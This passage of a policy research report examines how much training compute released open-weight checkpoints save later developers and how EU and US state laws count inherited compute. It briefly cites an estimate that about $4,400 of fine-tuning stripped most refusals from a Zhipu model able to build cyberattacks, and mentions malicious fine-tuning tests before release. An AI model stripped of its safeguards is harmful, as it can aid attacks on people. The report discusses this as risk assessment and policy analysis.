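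Developers often don't want a larger model. Cursor chose K2.5 partly for its speed, and enlarging a model makes it slower and more expensive to run for every customer. A company that does want a larger model can usually download one. Enlarging a model made more sense for Upstage in 2023, when there were few good open models between 7 and 70 billion parameters.

### How many models descend from released weights

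Most of the public record of reuse is on Hugging Face, the largest repository of open models. *Anatomy of a Machine Learning Ecosystem* (Laufer, Oderinwale and Kleinberg, 2025) traced family trees among 1.86 million models there by linking fine-tuned models to their parents. During 2025, Alibaba's Qwen overtook Llama as the most common parent of new models. Most of these descendants are small fine-tunes, compressed copies or conversions to other file formats, so their number reflects how widely people use a model family but is a poor measure of compute saved.

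The trees also depend on uploaders naming the parent, and they leave out models that companies keep private, such as Composer 2. The US House Homeland Security Committee (2026) and the Select Committee on the Chinese Communist Party had the same difficulty when they investigated American companies' use of Chinese open-weight models. They published their joint report on 20 November 2026, after seven months of document requests and briefings. Their chairmen warn that a company can download a model once, adapt it, rename it and build it into other products without disclosing where it came from. They note that Composer 2's origin became public only because an outsider identified it.

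Bot Mutiny's *Airbnb, DoorDash, Cursor Use Chinese AI, House Says* (2026) summarises the committees' findings on three companies. Airbnb runs customised Qwen models for customer support. One handles about 80,000 conversations a day, and another summarises about 250,000 support cases and calls. DoorDash had put 25 Chinese model families to serious use, which it defined as spending at least $5,000 on computing and serving. Neither company had paid a Chinese developer. Only Cursor was building a flagship model, and the Airbnb and DoorDash cases look like the small fine-tunes common on Hugging Face. Over the preceding year, Chinese models made up 41% of downloads on the leading repository.

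DoorDash also told the committees that replacing a model built into a larger system could take up to six months, but that it could switch most other uses almost at once. When developers can switch between several comparable public models, removing one means they lose only the difference between it and the next best. Cursor had such alternatives to K2.5, since GLM-5 and DeepSeek V3.2 were also on its list. The 6e24 FLOP is the most that K2.5 could have saved compared with having no open model at all. The saving was probably much smaller compared with the alternatives available in early 2026.

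Changing a released model's behaviour can cost very little. The committees cite an estimate that about $4,400 was enough to cut the refusal rate of Zhipu's newest open model from roughly 95% to between 3% and 6%. The same model can build working cyberattacks by itself, according to an assessment by the US standards agency NIST and a frontier developer. Someone who wants only that ability gets nearly the whole benefit of Zhipu's training for a few thousand dollars.

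The committees were concerned with dependence and security and did not set out to measure compute. They argue that much of China's progress rests on outputs taken from American models, and they cite a September 2026 advisory in which three US security agencies accuse six leading Chinese developers of distilling American models on an industrial scale. If that is right, the compute used to train a Chinese release is only part of what went into it, and anyone who builds on the release also gets some of the benefit of the American training.

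The House report may change which models companies build on. Anysphere told the committees that it would explore phasing out Chinese open-weight models because of geopolitical risk, but it has made no decision and set no timetable (Constantin, 2026, *Cursor, Airbnb and DoorDash run Chinese AI models, House report finds*). The committees also recommend a standard for recording a model's origin, which would make derived models easier to count.

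### Why almost everyone starts from a finished model

None of the companies described here built on another developer's intermediate checkpoint. The public ones, such as those of Pythia and OLMo, compete with the finished models of their own series, and they come from research groups whose models are weaker than the best from Moonshot, Alibaba or DeepSeek. A team choosing a base for a commercial product wants the most knowledge it can get for free. Cursor's three candidates were all finished frontier-scale models, and the strongest and weakest were still 14 points apart on its knowledge test, so a half-trained model would have been unlikely to make the list.

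Few products have been built on intermediate checkpoints because developers have had finished models to use instead. They would choose differently if the only public copy of a strong model were an unfinished one, but no major developer has released an unfinished model and then withheld the final version, so there is no case to study. The scarcity of such products is therefore poor evidence that an intermediate checkpoint would be useless. Moonshot's K2 was a finished product at release, but it became an intermediate step toward K2.5 and supplied half of that model's training compute.

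## How much of a later developer's total compute is saved

Cursor's claim that a quarter of Composer 2's compute came from its base covers only the compute behind one finished model. It leaves out trial runs, failed runs and models that never reached customers. This other work uses most of the compute at most developers, so a release that saves a large part of one training run may save only a small part of a developer's total compute.

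### Final runs are a minority of research compute

The best evidence on this is *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending* (Denain and Wu, 2026), from Epoch AI, a research group that tracks the computing behind AI. It compares what MiniMax, Z.ai (also known as Zhipu) and OpenAI spent on research and development (R&D) compute with what it cost to train the models they released. MiniMax and Z.ai, both Chinese developers, disclosed their R&D compute when they listed in Hong Kong in January 2026. The OpenAI figure is an earlier Epoch AI estimate based on documents that investors saw in September 2024, so it includes a projection for the final quarter of that year.

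| Company | R&D compute spending | Share spent on final runs | Other spending per dollar of final runs | Share of the whole budget saved if a release saves 20% of the final runs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | $5 billion | 9.6% | $9.4 | 1.9% |
| MiniMax | $141 million | 22.6% | $3.4 | 4.5% |
| Z.ai | $216 million | 12.3% | $7.1 | 2.5% |

The last column uses the earlier worked example, in which a release cut the compute for a larger model by 20%. It assumes the release leaves the experiments unchanged.

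These are shares of spending. The final runs' share of FLOP is higher because experiments leave chips idle more often. If experiments used the chips half as efficiently, Z.ai's 12.3% of spending would be about 22% of its FLOP. MiniMax's larger share depends heavily on one video model, for which Denain and Wu had to guess a training cost between $5 million and $51 million. Excluding the company's video models lowers the share to about 12%, but that is an underestimate because the total still includes the experiments behind those models.

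Detailed accounts published by research groups also show that most compute goes to development. Morrison, Smith and Strubell attributed 82% of the GPU-hours behind the Allen Institute's Olmo 3 models to development, according to *A Full Accounting of Models' GPU Use*. *Environmental Footprint of GenAI Research* (2026) attributes under 4% of the compute for Moshi, a speech model, to final training, 71% to design and tuning, and almost 14% to debugging and failed runs. These figures exclude the development of the language model inside Moshi.

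### Which experiments a released model replaces

A company that can copy what works from the leaders should need fewer experiments, so final runs should take a larger share of its budget. Epoch AI's *Keeping up with the GPTs* (2026) argues from the MiniMax and Z.ai figures that copying has not removed the expense of experiments, since both firms still spend far more on them than on final runs. But Denain and Wu call the evidence inconclusive, because MiniMax's share fits the prediction and Z.ai's does not.

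The evidence about released weights is even weaker. Both companies pretrain their own models, so they mostly copied ideas and, if Anthropic's accusation against MiniMax is right, the outputs of Anthropic's Claude models. A company with a fixed budget may also spend any savings on more experiments, in which case the ratio would not change.

A released base model saves a developer the experiments behind its pretraining only while the developer keeps using that model. The weights do not reveal the training recipe, so a developer who later wants a different base, as Cursor did, has to work out its own recipe. The Allen Institute for AI's *OMAI compute now live* argues that publishing data, methods and checkpoints together lets other groups skip experiments that someone has already documented. Most of that benefit comes from the documentation.

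Developers who start from a released checkpoint still have to run post-training experiments. According to an appendix in a handbook published by Manning, developing a post-training recipe takes 10 to 100 times the compute of the final few runs. For Tülu 3, the Allen Institute's team started from Meta's released Llama 3.1 models and still ran thousands of experiments and evaluations on models of about 7 billion parameters. This part of the work is also growing. Epoch AI's *Why GPT-5 used less training compute than GPT-4.5* (2025) estimates that GPT-5's final run was smaller than GPT-4.5's, while OpenAI's projected R&D compute spending rose from about $5 billion to $9 billion.

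The share of compute saved depends heavily on how experiments are split between pretraining and post-training, and nobody has published that split. If a release saved a company with Z.ai's ratio the whole final run but none of the experiments, the company would save 12% of its R&D compute. If the release also replaced half of the experiments, the saving would be 56%. A firm that only post-trains other people's models may be near the upper figure, while one that plans to pretrain its own next model is probably near or below the lower one.

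### Magic and the cost of matching DeepSeek V4 Pro

A released checkpoint can save a later developer at most the compute they would need to match it, which can be far less than the compute originally used to train it. The largest published gap comes from Magic, a small startup that builds coding models. Its *>10x More Efficient Pretraining* (2026) reports matching the base model of DeepSeek V4 Pro with about 50 times less compute.

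Magic trained models with its current recipe at several scales and measured their loss per byte of text, so that models with different tokenizers could be compared fairly. It then fitted a curve to the results and used it to estimate how much compute the recipe would need to match each open model. By the 6ND formula, DeepSeek used 9.67e24 FLOP to train V4 Pro. Magic's recipe would match V4 Pro's loss on private code with 2.0e23 FLOP, 48 times less. V4 Pro's weights could therefore save Magic at most about 2e23 FLOP, which is 2% of what DeepSeek used and about an eighth of Magic's own largest run with this recipe.

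The ceiling varies with the kind of text:

| Text | Magic's advantage over V4 Pro | Most that V4 Pro could save Magic (FLOP) |
|---|---|---|
| Solutions to mathematics problems | 127 times | 7.6e22 |
| Computer science papers | 120 times | 8.1e22 |
| Private code | 48 times | 2.0e23 |
| Physics papers | 29 times | 3.3e23 |
| Mathematics papers | 21 times | 4.6e23 |

Magic made these measurements of its own unreleased model, on subjects it cares about. It deliberately gave little weight to local news, sport and facts about notable people, so V4 Pro's weights may be worth a good deal more to a developer who wants those. The testing looks careful, since Magic removed documents that overlapped with its training data and had an outside company check the baseline figures. Any test documents that leaked into the open models' training data would have favoured those models.

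The Magic model that matched V4 Pro's loss on code did not match its results on competition mathematics. After a short run of reinforcement learning, it solved 31% of a private set of problems, compared with 65% for the finished V4 Pro. Magic presumes that the other developers used orders of magnitude more compute on reinforcement learning, so the gap may be weak evidence about the base models.

Better methods probably don't explain all of the factor of 50. DeepSeek trained V4 Pro on about 675 tokens per active parameter, far more than the amount that minimises training compute. The refitted scaling law of Besiroglu and colleagues suggests that a larger model could have reached the same loss with roughly a third of the compute, though this estimate extrapolates very far beyond the data used to fit the law.

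The factor also leaves out the compute Magic used to find the recipe. For each proposed change, Magic trains three models that span a hundredfold range of compute, and every few months it does a full-scale run. The three earlier generations of full-scale runs took 6.5e24 FLOP in total, two thirds of what V4 Pro took. The current recipe then matched V4 Pro with 1.6e23 FLOP. The same release can save much more compute for a company without that recipe.

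### What a checkpoint is worth after one and two years

Magic's result is one company's, and outside researchers have estimated how fast the compute needed for a given capability usually falls. Epoch AI's *Algorithmic progress in language models* found that it halved about every eight months, which is 2.8-fold a year. Later estimates spread out widely on both sides of that:

- Gundlach, in *Measuring the Dark Energy of AI Progress*, looked at a public contest to train a small model to a fixed loss as fast as possible. The gain there was about 1.6-fold a year with data and model size held constant, and about 2.2-fold with better use of data.
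- Tadepalli (2026), in *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion*, pooled four estimates into a rate of about 2.5-fold a year, with a range of 1.5 to 7.5. The main input measures the compute for running models, not for training them.
- Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, put 179 models on one capability scale by combining 38 benchmarks. They estimate a sixfold fall in training compute a year, with a range from none to 50-fold.
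- Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress* gives a best guess of tenfold a year including post-training, and an 80% interval of 2 to 50.
- In *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year*, the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), an AI safety group, drew lines through the least compute-intensive models at each capability level. The headline results are 16-fold and 60-fold, but individual levels ranged from 2-fold to 30,000-fold, and the author expects about 20-fold.

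Dividing 1e25 FLOP by each rate, once for every year, gives the most compute that a checkpoint trained with 1e25 FLOP could save a developer who has kept up with the best recipes.

| Source of the rate | Yearly fall in compute | Ceiling after one year (FLOP) | Ceiling after two years (FLOP) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gundlach | 1.6-fold | 6.3e24 | 3.9e24 |
| Tadepalli | 2.5-fold | 4.0e24 | 1.6e24 |
| Ho and colleagues | 6-fold | 1.7e24 | 2.8e23 |
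| Epoch AI | 10-fold | 1.0e24 | 1.0e23 |
| MIRI | 20-fold | 5.0e23 | 2.5e22 |

The two fastest rates overstate how quickly a base model ages, because they include gains in post-training. A developer can apply a new post-training method to last year's base model as well as to a new one. Epoch AI estimates that the techniques behind reasoning models cut the pretraining needed for a given performance roughly tenfold, which made existing checkpoints more useful. Only better pretraining makes them easier to replace. The slowest rate understates aging because it ignores better data. The rates of 2.5 and 6 are the most reasonable for a base model, and at those rates a 1e25 FLOP checkpoint is worth 2e24 to 4e24 FLOP after one year and 3e23 to 1.6e24 after two. Even 6 is probably somewhat high, since it is based on the benchmark scores of finished models.

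*The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)* cites a guess by Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, that algorithmic progress is about fourfold a year, which lies between the 2.5-fold and sixfold rates. A 50-fold gain takes a little over two years at sixfold a year and more than four years at 2.5-fold. V4 Pro came out in the same year as Magic's result, so either Magic is far ahead of the usual pace or its comparison overstates its gain, or both.

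Released checkpoints may lose value more slowly for small developers. In *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues (2025) found that transformers needed 7.9 times less compute than LSTMs, the older design they replaced, to reach an easy loss target and 29 times less to reach a harder one. Where gains grow with scale like this, developers with little compute benefit less, so matching an old checkpoint takes them more compute than the average yearly rate of algorithmic progress suggests.

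At the frontier, by contrast, the share saved falls over time, because training runs grow while the maximum compute the checkpoint could save shrinks. Epoch AI estimates that the compute used in the largest runs grows about fivefold a year. A company that keeps pace and trained at 1e25 FLOP when the checkpoint appeared would use 5e25 a year later and 2.5e26 the year after. At Tadepalli's rate, the checkpoint could save at most 8% of the 5e25 run and 0.6% of the 2.5e26 run, before accounting for experiments.

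### Architecture, tokenizer, data and licence

A developer who builds on an old checkpoint can still adopt a better optimiser, learning-rate schedule or data mixture. But the tokenizer, attention type and layer width are hard to change, and any inefficiency in them affects all the compute used after the download.

This can quickly cancel the saving. In the worked example, the release let a developer use 3.2e24 FLOP to reach a result that would take 4e24 from scratch. A fresh run with a design 1.25 times more efficient would also need 3.2e24 FLOP, so the release would save nothing. Gundlach and colleagues collected estimates of larger gains, 1.68-fold for better tokenizers and twofold for mixtures of experts, although they consider the tokenizer figure highly uncertain. Replacing the vocabulary or upcycling can recover some of the difference, with the losses described earlier.

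An old design can also take more compute to run. According to DeepSeek figures quoted by the blogger Simon Willison, V4 Pro uses 27% as much compute per token as V3.2 when reading a million tokens at once, even though V4 Pro has more active parameters. A company with many customers might decide against using a free checkpoint for that reason alone.

Older weights were also trained on older data, some of which is of no use to later developers. *Most Algorithmic Progress is Data Progress* (Beren Millidge, 2025) argues that Llama 2 probably knows more than Qwen3 about obscure forum posts from 2008 and historical spam, and that nobody values this knowledge. The compute used to learn it counts towards Llama 2's sunk compute, but no later developer would want to reproduce it. Missing knowledge of events after the data cutoff is a smaller problem, judging by Barnett's results on newer mathematics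 papers.

A licence either allows a developer to use a checkpoint or forbids it. Meta's licence for Llama 3.1, for instance, requires companies with more than 700 million monthly users to ask for permission, which excludes a few firms that have little need of the model. Licences don't limit the compute saved by developers willing to ignore them.

### Who gains most

Epoch AI points out that a technique for using compute better helps companies with a tenth of the leaders' compute catch up only if it helps them more than it helps the leaders. Most published ideas don't give them that advantage, because the leaders read the same papers, hire from the same pool of researchers, and can copy from open models too. According to Epoch AI figures, Anthropic spent $4.1 billion on training in 2025, more than eleven times what MiniMax and Z.ai together spent on R&D compute. Shared ideas seem unlikely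 to close a gap that large.

Released weights help developers more unevenly, because they raise everyone below the released model to its level but do nothing for a company that already has a better one. With mid-range values in Denain and Wu's conversion (chips at a quarter of peak speed, $2.25 per chip-hour), 1e25 FLOP costs about $25 million. That is 18% of MiniMax's yearly R&D compute spending, but only 0.05% of the roughly $50 billion that OpenAI has committed to compute for 2026, according to Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer*. OpenAI would have no use for the weights anyway. Downloading the weights also saves time. Epoch AI assumes that a new training run takes three months, during which the leading developers keep advancing.

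Training on a stronger model's outputs also helps developers with little compute, but Epoch AI guesses that it shrinks a tenfold compute gap several-fold without closing it. The gains on single benchmarks can be much larger. When DeepSeek distilled its R1 reasoning model into Alibaba's smaller Qwen2.5 models, the pretraining compute needed for a given score fell several-fold on GPQA, a test of graduate-level science, and by orders of magnitude on MATH, a set of competition problems. The smallest distilled model, with 1.5 billion parameters, scored 83.9% on MATH against R1's 97.3%, but only 33.8% on GPQA against R1's 71.5%.

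Released checkpoints save the most compute for developers who lack both the compute and the recipe to match them, and who want to build on the released model itself. For example, a developer with a total budget of 1e24 FLOP has no other way to get a model as good as a year-old checkpoint that would take 4e24 FLOP to match. V4 Pro could save Magic very little, even though Magic has far fewer chips than the large companies, because Magic's recipe makes V4 Pro easy to match.

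## What current laws and release policies count

How much compute a release saves depends on who uses it, but the laws on large AI models mostly rely on fixed FLOP thresholds. When a developer builds on another developer's checkpoint, the European Union counts the compute already spent on that checkpoint and puts duties on some of the developers who build on it. California, New York and Illinois also count this compute towards a model's total, but their definitions may not cover the developer who built on the checkpoint. None of these laws requires the original developer to estimate how much compute a release saves others, and New York repealed the clause that came closest to doing so.

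### What the European Union counts

The EU's AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model poses systemic risk if its cumulative training compute exceeds 1e25 FLOP. Its provider, the company that develops it and puts it on the market, must then evaluate the model, reduce its risks, report serious incidents and keep it secure. Lighter duties, mainly on documentation and copyright, start at about 1e23 FLOP for models that generate language, images or video. The European Commission's guidelines explain which compute to include in the total. They are not binding, but the Commission bases its enforcement on them, and it has been able to fine providers since 2 August 2026.

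A developer who starts from existing weights must count all the compute that went into them, however little of it the release saved. Someone who prunes Llama 3.1 8B to half its size and retrains it would have to count the roughly 7e23 FLOP that Meta used, although the pruning experiments suggest a saving of well under 1% of that.

By contrast, a developer can leave out all the compute used to train a teacher model it distils from. Distillation saved only about 1% of the teacher's training compute in the earlier worked case, so counting none of that compute is much closer to the actual saving than counting all of it.

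The compute used to generate synthetic training data counts if the data stay private. A developer who generates 100 samples and trains on the best 10 must count the compute for all 100. Compute for public synthetic data does not count, since the Commission thinks developers may be unable to tell such data from other public text. In the German project described earlier, rewriting web pages took twice as much compute as training a model on the result, so the model's total would triple if the developers kept the text private but not change if they published it. That project is far too small for any threshold to apply, but the developers of a larger one could get below 1e25 FLOP by publishing their data.

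The Commission counts less compute for models without systemic risk. Only compute that directly updates the model's parameters counts towards the 1e23 threshold, so generating data doesn't count, even when the data are private. The general rule for the 1e25 threshold covers all compute that adds to a model's capabilities, so it probably includes running a teacher alongside a student to read the teacher's probabilities. Exploratory experiments don't count if their only result is what people learned from them.

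Providers must say whether they trained on text from other AI models, and name those models, according to Mondaq's *European Commission Releases Mandatory Template for Public Disclosure of AI Training Data*.

### An unfinished checkpoint in Europe

The Commission treats everything a provider does to a model after the large pretraining run starts as work on the same model. Moonshot, for example, would have to add the compute for K2.5 to the compute for K2. On the estimates given earlier, the total is about 6e24 FLOP, still below the threshold.

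This rule can treat identical intermediate checkpoints differently. Suppose a company plans a run of 2e25 FLOP and publishes a checkpoint at 4e24. It must notify the Commission within two weeks of learning that the run will pass 1e25, which normally means before training starts. But the duties to assess and reduce systemic risk begin only when the run passes 1e25, and by then anyone can have downloaded the checkpoint. A second company that publishes an identical checkpoint and stops training there never has to notify anyone, even though its release saves later developers the same amount of compute.

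Uploading weights to a public repository counts as placing a model on the market, but only when done in the course of a commercial activity. A research group that publishes checkpoints purely for study may therefore have no duties.

### The one-third test

The European Commission treats a developer who modifies someone else's model as the provider of the modified version if the modification takes more than a third of the original model's training compute. The Commission chose a ratio because training a larger model on the same amount of new data takes more compute, so a fixed limit would be stricter for developers who modify large models. Its *General FAQ* describes modifications that pass this threshold as exceptional, but the Commission expects them to become more common as developers use more compute.

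Take a released model that used 9e24 FLOP, just under the systemic-risk threshold, and a developer who adds 20%:

1. The developer adds 1.8e24 FLOP, and a third of the original compute is 3e24, so the developer does not become a provider.
2. The modified model has a cumulative total of 1.08e25 FLOP, which is over the threshold.
3. The original company's own model still has 9e24 FLOP, so that company has no systemic-risk duties either.

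Nobody has to assess the resulting model, even though it is above the threshold. If the original company had added the same 1.8e24 FLOP itself, it would have had to notify the Commission and take on the full set of duties. An outside developer who added 40% would have the same obligations, because the total of 1.26e25 FLOP includes the inherited compute. The example is realistic, since DeepSeek used about 9.67e24 FLOP to pretrain V4 Pro, although reinforcement learning and private synthetic data may have already taken that model over the threshold.

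The answer changes if the original company keeps its training compute secret. A later developer who can't find out or estimate the figure must use a substitute limit, which is a third of 1e25 FLOP for a model with systemic risk and a third of 1e23 FLOP for any other. The second limit is about 3.3e22 FLOP, or 0.4% of the 9e24 FLOP in the example. The same 20% addition is more than fifty times that limit, so the developer becomes a provider. Most open-weight developers publish a parameter count, and many publish a token count, so the substitute limit should apply mainly to the more secretive ones.

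Small modifications can also add up. If four developers in a row each add 20% to the training compute of the model they received, together they roughly double it without any of them passing the test.

Most of the modifications described earlier fall far below the one-third threshold. NVIDIA's continued pretraining added 3.75%, and the Portuguese adaptations of Qwen3 added at most 0.25%. Growing a model, by contrast, takes new compute on the scale of the original training. The test therefore tends to cover developers who use a release to build something much bigger, but not those who got almost everything from the release.

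That is reasonable if a lightly modified model poses about the same risk as the original. As a counterexample, an estimated $4,400 was enough to remove most of the refusals from Zhipu's newest model. At $25 million for 1e25 FLOP, $4,400 buys about 1.8e21 FLOP, nearly two thousand times less than the substitute limit for a model with systemic risk. The Commission treats the compute figure only as an indication of whether the modification significantly changed the model's generality, capabilities or systemic risk. Removing the refusals could therefore make someone a provider, but the Commission would have to decide this even though the compute used was far below its limit.

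### What Europe asks of the original developer

The Commission puts these duties on whoever makes a large modification because it believes the original provider "cannot reasonably foresee" how such a modification will change the systemic risk. In effect, it does not ask original developers what others could build from their weights with a large amount of new compute. Its reasoning is fair for any particular modification but less convincing for the average effect, since researchers have measured how much compute developers typically save by growing an existing model or continuing its pretraining.

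Unlike developers who keep their weights private, providers of free and open-source models trained with less than 1e25 FLOP don't have to write technical documentation for regulators or for companies that use the model. They still need a copyright policy and a public summary of their training data. The exemption applies only if the licence lets anyone modify the model and pass it on, the terms that make a release most useful to later developers. Meta's licence for Llama 3.1 would probably not qualify, because the Commission rules out licences that require extra permission above a certain number of monthly users.

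### California, New York and Illinois

California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, defines a frontier model as one trained with more than 1e26 FLOP, ten times the EU threshold. The law's text, archived in AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), counts compute from the original training run and any later fine-tuning, reinforcement learning or other material modification. New York and Illinois use the same definition. None of the three laws mentions teacher models or synthetic data, so a company could train a model on the outputs of a much larger one and count only the new model's training compute.

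California's definition of a frontier developer is narrower than its definition of a frontier model, because the developer must itself have used, or intend to use, enough compute to pass the threshold. Suppose a company downloads a model trained with 8e25 FLOP and trains it with another 3e25. The result is a frontier model because its total is 1.1e26 FLOP, but the company used only 3e25, and the original developer's model was below the threshold. On the most natural reading, the law then covers the model but neither of the companies that trained it.

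The New York State Senate (2026) copied California's wording in its amended RAISE Act, which takes effect on 1 January 2027. The Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* (SB 315) omits the phrase about compute that the person has used. It covers anyone who trains a frontier model "using computing power that meets the technical specifications", which could include inherited compute. Cooley's *New York's Frontier AI Law Gets a California Makeover* (2026) advises companies that fine-tune or retrain frontier models to check whether New York's law covers them. That law does not cover companies that only host others' models or build applications on them, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026).

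The table applies the European and state rules to four cases. The figures for Composer 2 are the rough estimates given earlier.

| Case | European Union | California and New York | Illinois |
|---|---|---|---|
| Composer 2: 6e24 inherited, 1.8e25 added | Builder is a provider, with systemic risk presumed | Below the threshold | Below the threshold |
| 3e25 added to a release of 8e25 | Builder is a provider, with systemic risk presumed | Frontier model, but probably no frontier developer | Builder may be a frontier developer |
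| 2e25 added to a release of 1.5e26 | Builder is not a provider | Only the original developer is covered | Original developer is covered, and the builder may be |
| 5e24 used to train a student on text from a 3e26 teacher | Builder is a provider of a new model, with systemic risk only if generating the text takes the total past 1e25 | Below the threshold | Below the threshold |

A developer that passes the compute threshold still has few duties unless it and its affiliates earned more than $500 million in the previous year. Smaller frontier developers must publish a short report on each new model and disclose serious incidents. Larger ones must also publish a framework for managing catastrophic risk and, in Illinois from 2028, pay for an independent audit each year. Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* describes the audit requirement as the first in any state. Crowell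 & Moring's *Illinois Imposes Transparency and Safety Obligations on Frontier AI Systems* says a handful of models currently exceed the threshold and cites a projection of about 30 by 2027. The same page describes a federal executive order that set up a voluntary regime and left the director of the National Security Agency to set its compute threshold.

In these laws, "deploy" includes making a model available for others to modify or copy, so a company that publishes a frontier model's weights must also publish a report. A large developer's report must summarize its assessment of catastrophic risk. Such a risk can come from any incident "involving a frontier model", so the assessment could in principle extend to a second frontier model that someone builds from the first. The laws don't require the developer to consider that second model, and a dangerous model below 1e26 FLOP would not count.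 Illinois exempts access given mainly for research, which might cover some intermediate checkpoints, though it is hard to see how a developer could limit a public download to research.

SB 53 requires California's Department of Technology to recommend by 1 January 2027, and every year after that, whether to update the law's definitions. The legislature also noted in the law that models from smaller companies or models behind the frontier may become dangerous, and that it may then need to legislate again.

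### Clauses that lawmakers dropped

The first version of New York's RAISE Act, which the governor signed in December 2025, went further on both teacher models and later developers. The New York State Senate's *Responsible AI safety and education act* (2025) counted a model distilled from a frontier model as a frontier model too if its compute cost more than $5 million, or about 2e24 FLOP at the price used above. But the duties applied only to companies that had spent more than $100 million training frontier models, so a small company that distilled a large model for $6 million would have been exempt.

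The same version required developers to have a procedure for testing whether a model could "be used to create another frontier model" in a way that raised the risk of serious harm. Nothing in the current laws comes as close to covering what a release contributes indirectly. But only developers of models above 1e26 FLOP had to run the test, so it would have missed every weak or half-trained release below that level, and the legislature did not specify how to measure the contribution. In March 2026 lawmakers replaced the whole text with one close to California's. Cooley confirms that the new text dropped the distillation clause, along with a ban on deploying models that posed an unreasonable risk.

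California had tried a different approach in SB 1047, which Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed in September 2024. The bill treated a copy of a covered model as a derivative of the original if later developers had fine-tuned it with no more than 3e25 FLOP, according to AGORA's *Safe and Secure Innovation for Frontier AI Act (SB 1047)*. It would have barred a developer from releasing a covered model or a derivative if there was an unreasonable risk that it would cause or enable critical harm (Foley & Lardner, 2024). The original developer would have had to consider what others could do with up to 3e25 FLOP of additional compute, which is about as much as Cursor is estimated to have added to K2.5 for Composer 2.5. The restriction depended on how dangerous the resulting model was and did not account for the compute saved.

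### Export controls

Export rules have mostly not restricted published weights. In January 2025 the US Commerce Department issued a rule on exports of AI chips that also restricted the weights of closed models trained with more than 1e26 FLOP. The rule exempted models with public weights, and the department rescinded it that May. China's draft export controls of October 2026 exempt technology that is already public, so they would not stop anyone from building on weights that a Chinese company has released. Both exemptions depend on whether the weights are public, regardless of how much compute they might save a foreign developer.

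### What companies test before a release

California, New York and Illinois require large developers to have frameworks explaining how they identify dangerous capabilities, use outside testers and protect unreleased weights from theft. These requirements don't mention further training by other people after a release. They also don't apply to models like V4 Pro and Kimi K2.5, whose pretraining took less than a tenth of 1e26 FLOP, so none of the three states requires their developers to do such testing.

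Before OpenAI released the weights of its gpt-oss models in August 2025, it trained the larger one further to see how capable a malicious user could make it in biology and hacking. The resulting model stayed below the level that OpenAI's policy classes as high risk, and OpenAI went ahead with the release.

A test like this shows what someone can do with the released model at its original size and a fairly small amount of extra compute. It is a good check for changes that need little compute, such as removing refusals, but it does not cover a developer who doubles the model's depth, converts it into a mixture of experts or trains on new data for as long as the original run lasted. A half-trained checkpoint would probably pass easily, because a short burst of specialised training can't supply the general knowledge it lacks. A developer with enough compute to finish the run could still avoid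 repeating most of the training already done.

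## How a release threshold could count the saving

Current laws and company tests are based mainly on what a model can do as published or after a little extra training. A release threshold, the rule or test that decides whether a developer may publish a model's weights, could also count the compute that the weights save other people. This would be consistent with the usual standard for judging releases, which compares the world with the release to the world without it.

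### Marginal risk

*On the Societal Impact of Open Foundation Models* (Kapoor, Bommasani and colleagues, 2024) proposes judging open models by their marginal risk, meaning the risk they add beyond that of closed models and older technology such as web search. Under this proposal, an assessment should identify the threat, describe the risk and defences that exist without open models, give evidence that open models add to the risk, consider how easily people could defend against the added risk, and state its assumptions. Six of the seven misuse studies the paper reviews left out at least part of this.

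NTIA, the US agency that advises the president on telecommunications, adopted a similar standard in 2024. It counts a risk as marginal only if it is greater than the risk from closed models, from other technology and from already public weights. NTIA adds that publishing an unsafe open model is not wise just because equally unsafe ones exist. In January 2025 the *International AI Safety Report* (2025) described a "high-level consensus" in favour of judging openness by marginal risk.

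In practice, evaluators compare what the models can do. According to *Toward a Threat Actor Profiling Taxonomy for Pre-Release Risk Management* (2026), OpenAI's gpt-oss-120b scored 1.2 percentage points below the company's best closed model on a test of practical biology knowledge. Two open models from DeepSeek and Moonshot did about as well, so gpt-oss added little on that test.

Tse, Galeev and colleagues (2026) go further in *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework*, from the Chinese safety organisation Concordia AI and the developer Z.ai. They want developers to assess what a well-resourced outsider could extract from the weights through further training. They define such an outsider as having compute comparable to a developer's own team, so, taken literally, the assessment would include finishing an interrupted training run. But the tests they describe use only malicious fine-tuning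 and direct edits to the weights. They also recommend only light measures for models well below the frontier, which would probably include a half-trained model.

### Proposals that count inherited compute

The closest published proposal applies to the later developer. Pistillo and Villalobos (2025), in *Defending Compute Thresholds Against Legal Loopholes*, suggest lowering the legal compute threshold for anyone who reuses a model:

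- For a model built by distillation or similar reuse, the threshold would fall tenfold, from 1e25 to 1e24 FLOP in the EU.
- For an enlarged model, it would fall to 5e24 FLOP, or to 2e24 on a more cautious estimate of the saving.
- Fine-tuning compute would count towards the total once it passed 15% of the original training compute.

The 15% comes from a scaling law with an exponent of 0.15, under which a 2% lower loss takes 14.4% more compute. Pistillo and Villalobos look for a 2% improvement because they estimate that loss varies randomly by about 1% between similar runs, and a smaller gain might not be real. The 0.06 exponent in *InfiX-V1* would give about 40%, slightly above the one-third test that the EU later adopted.

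The discounts for reuse are cruder. The factor of ten comes mostly from how much smaller distilled models are than their teachers, which is a poor measure of how much compute the teacher saved. In one example of enlargement, the grown models needed about half the usual compute, but the small model they grew from had taken only 1% of it. Publishing that small model would save others at most the 1%, and the rest of the gain would come from the growth method. A flat discount treats a developer who grows a tiny model the same as one who finishes training someone else's very large one.

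Epoch AI's *The limited benefit of recycling foundation models* (2023) defines "adjusted compute" as the compute it would have taken to train a reused model from scratch. Dividing this by the compute the developer actually used gives the value of the reuse. A law could apply its threshold to adjusted compute, which would be better than choosing one discount for every developer.

*How to Catch a GPU* (2026) compares eight proposals for international treaties, one of which would ban training runs above 1e24 FLOP and post-training above 1e23 FLOP. The lower limit would restrict how much post-training people could do on a model, wherever they got it.

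All of these rules apply to the later developer, who may be in another country or may ignore them. A rule about the release can apply before the weights are public, but it has to rely on a forecast of how much compute later developers will save.

### A step-by-step calculation

The forecast could combine the measurements from each route in six steps:

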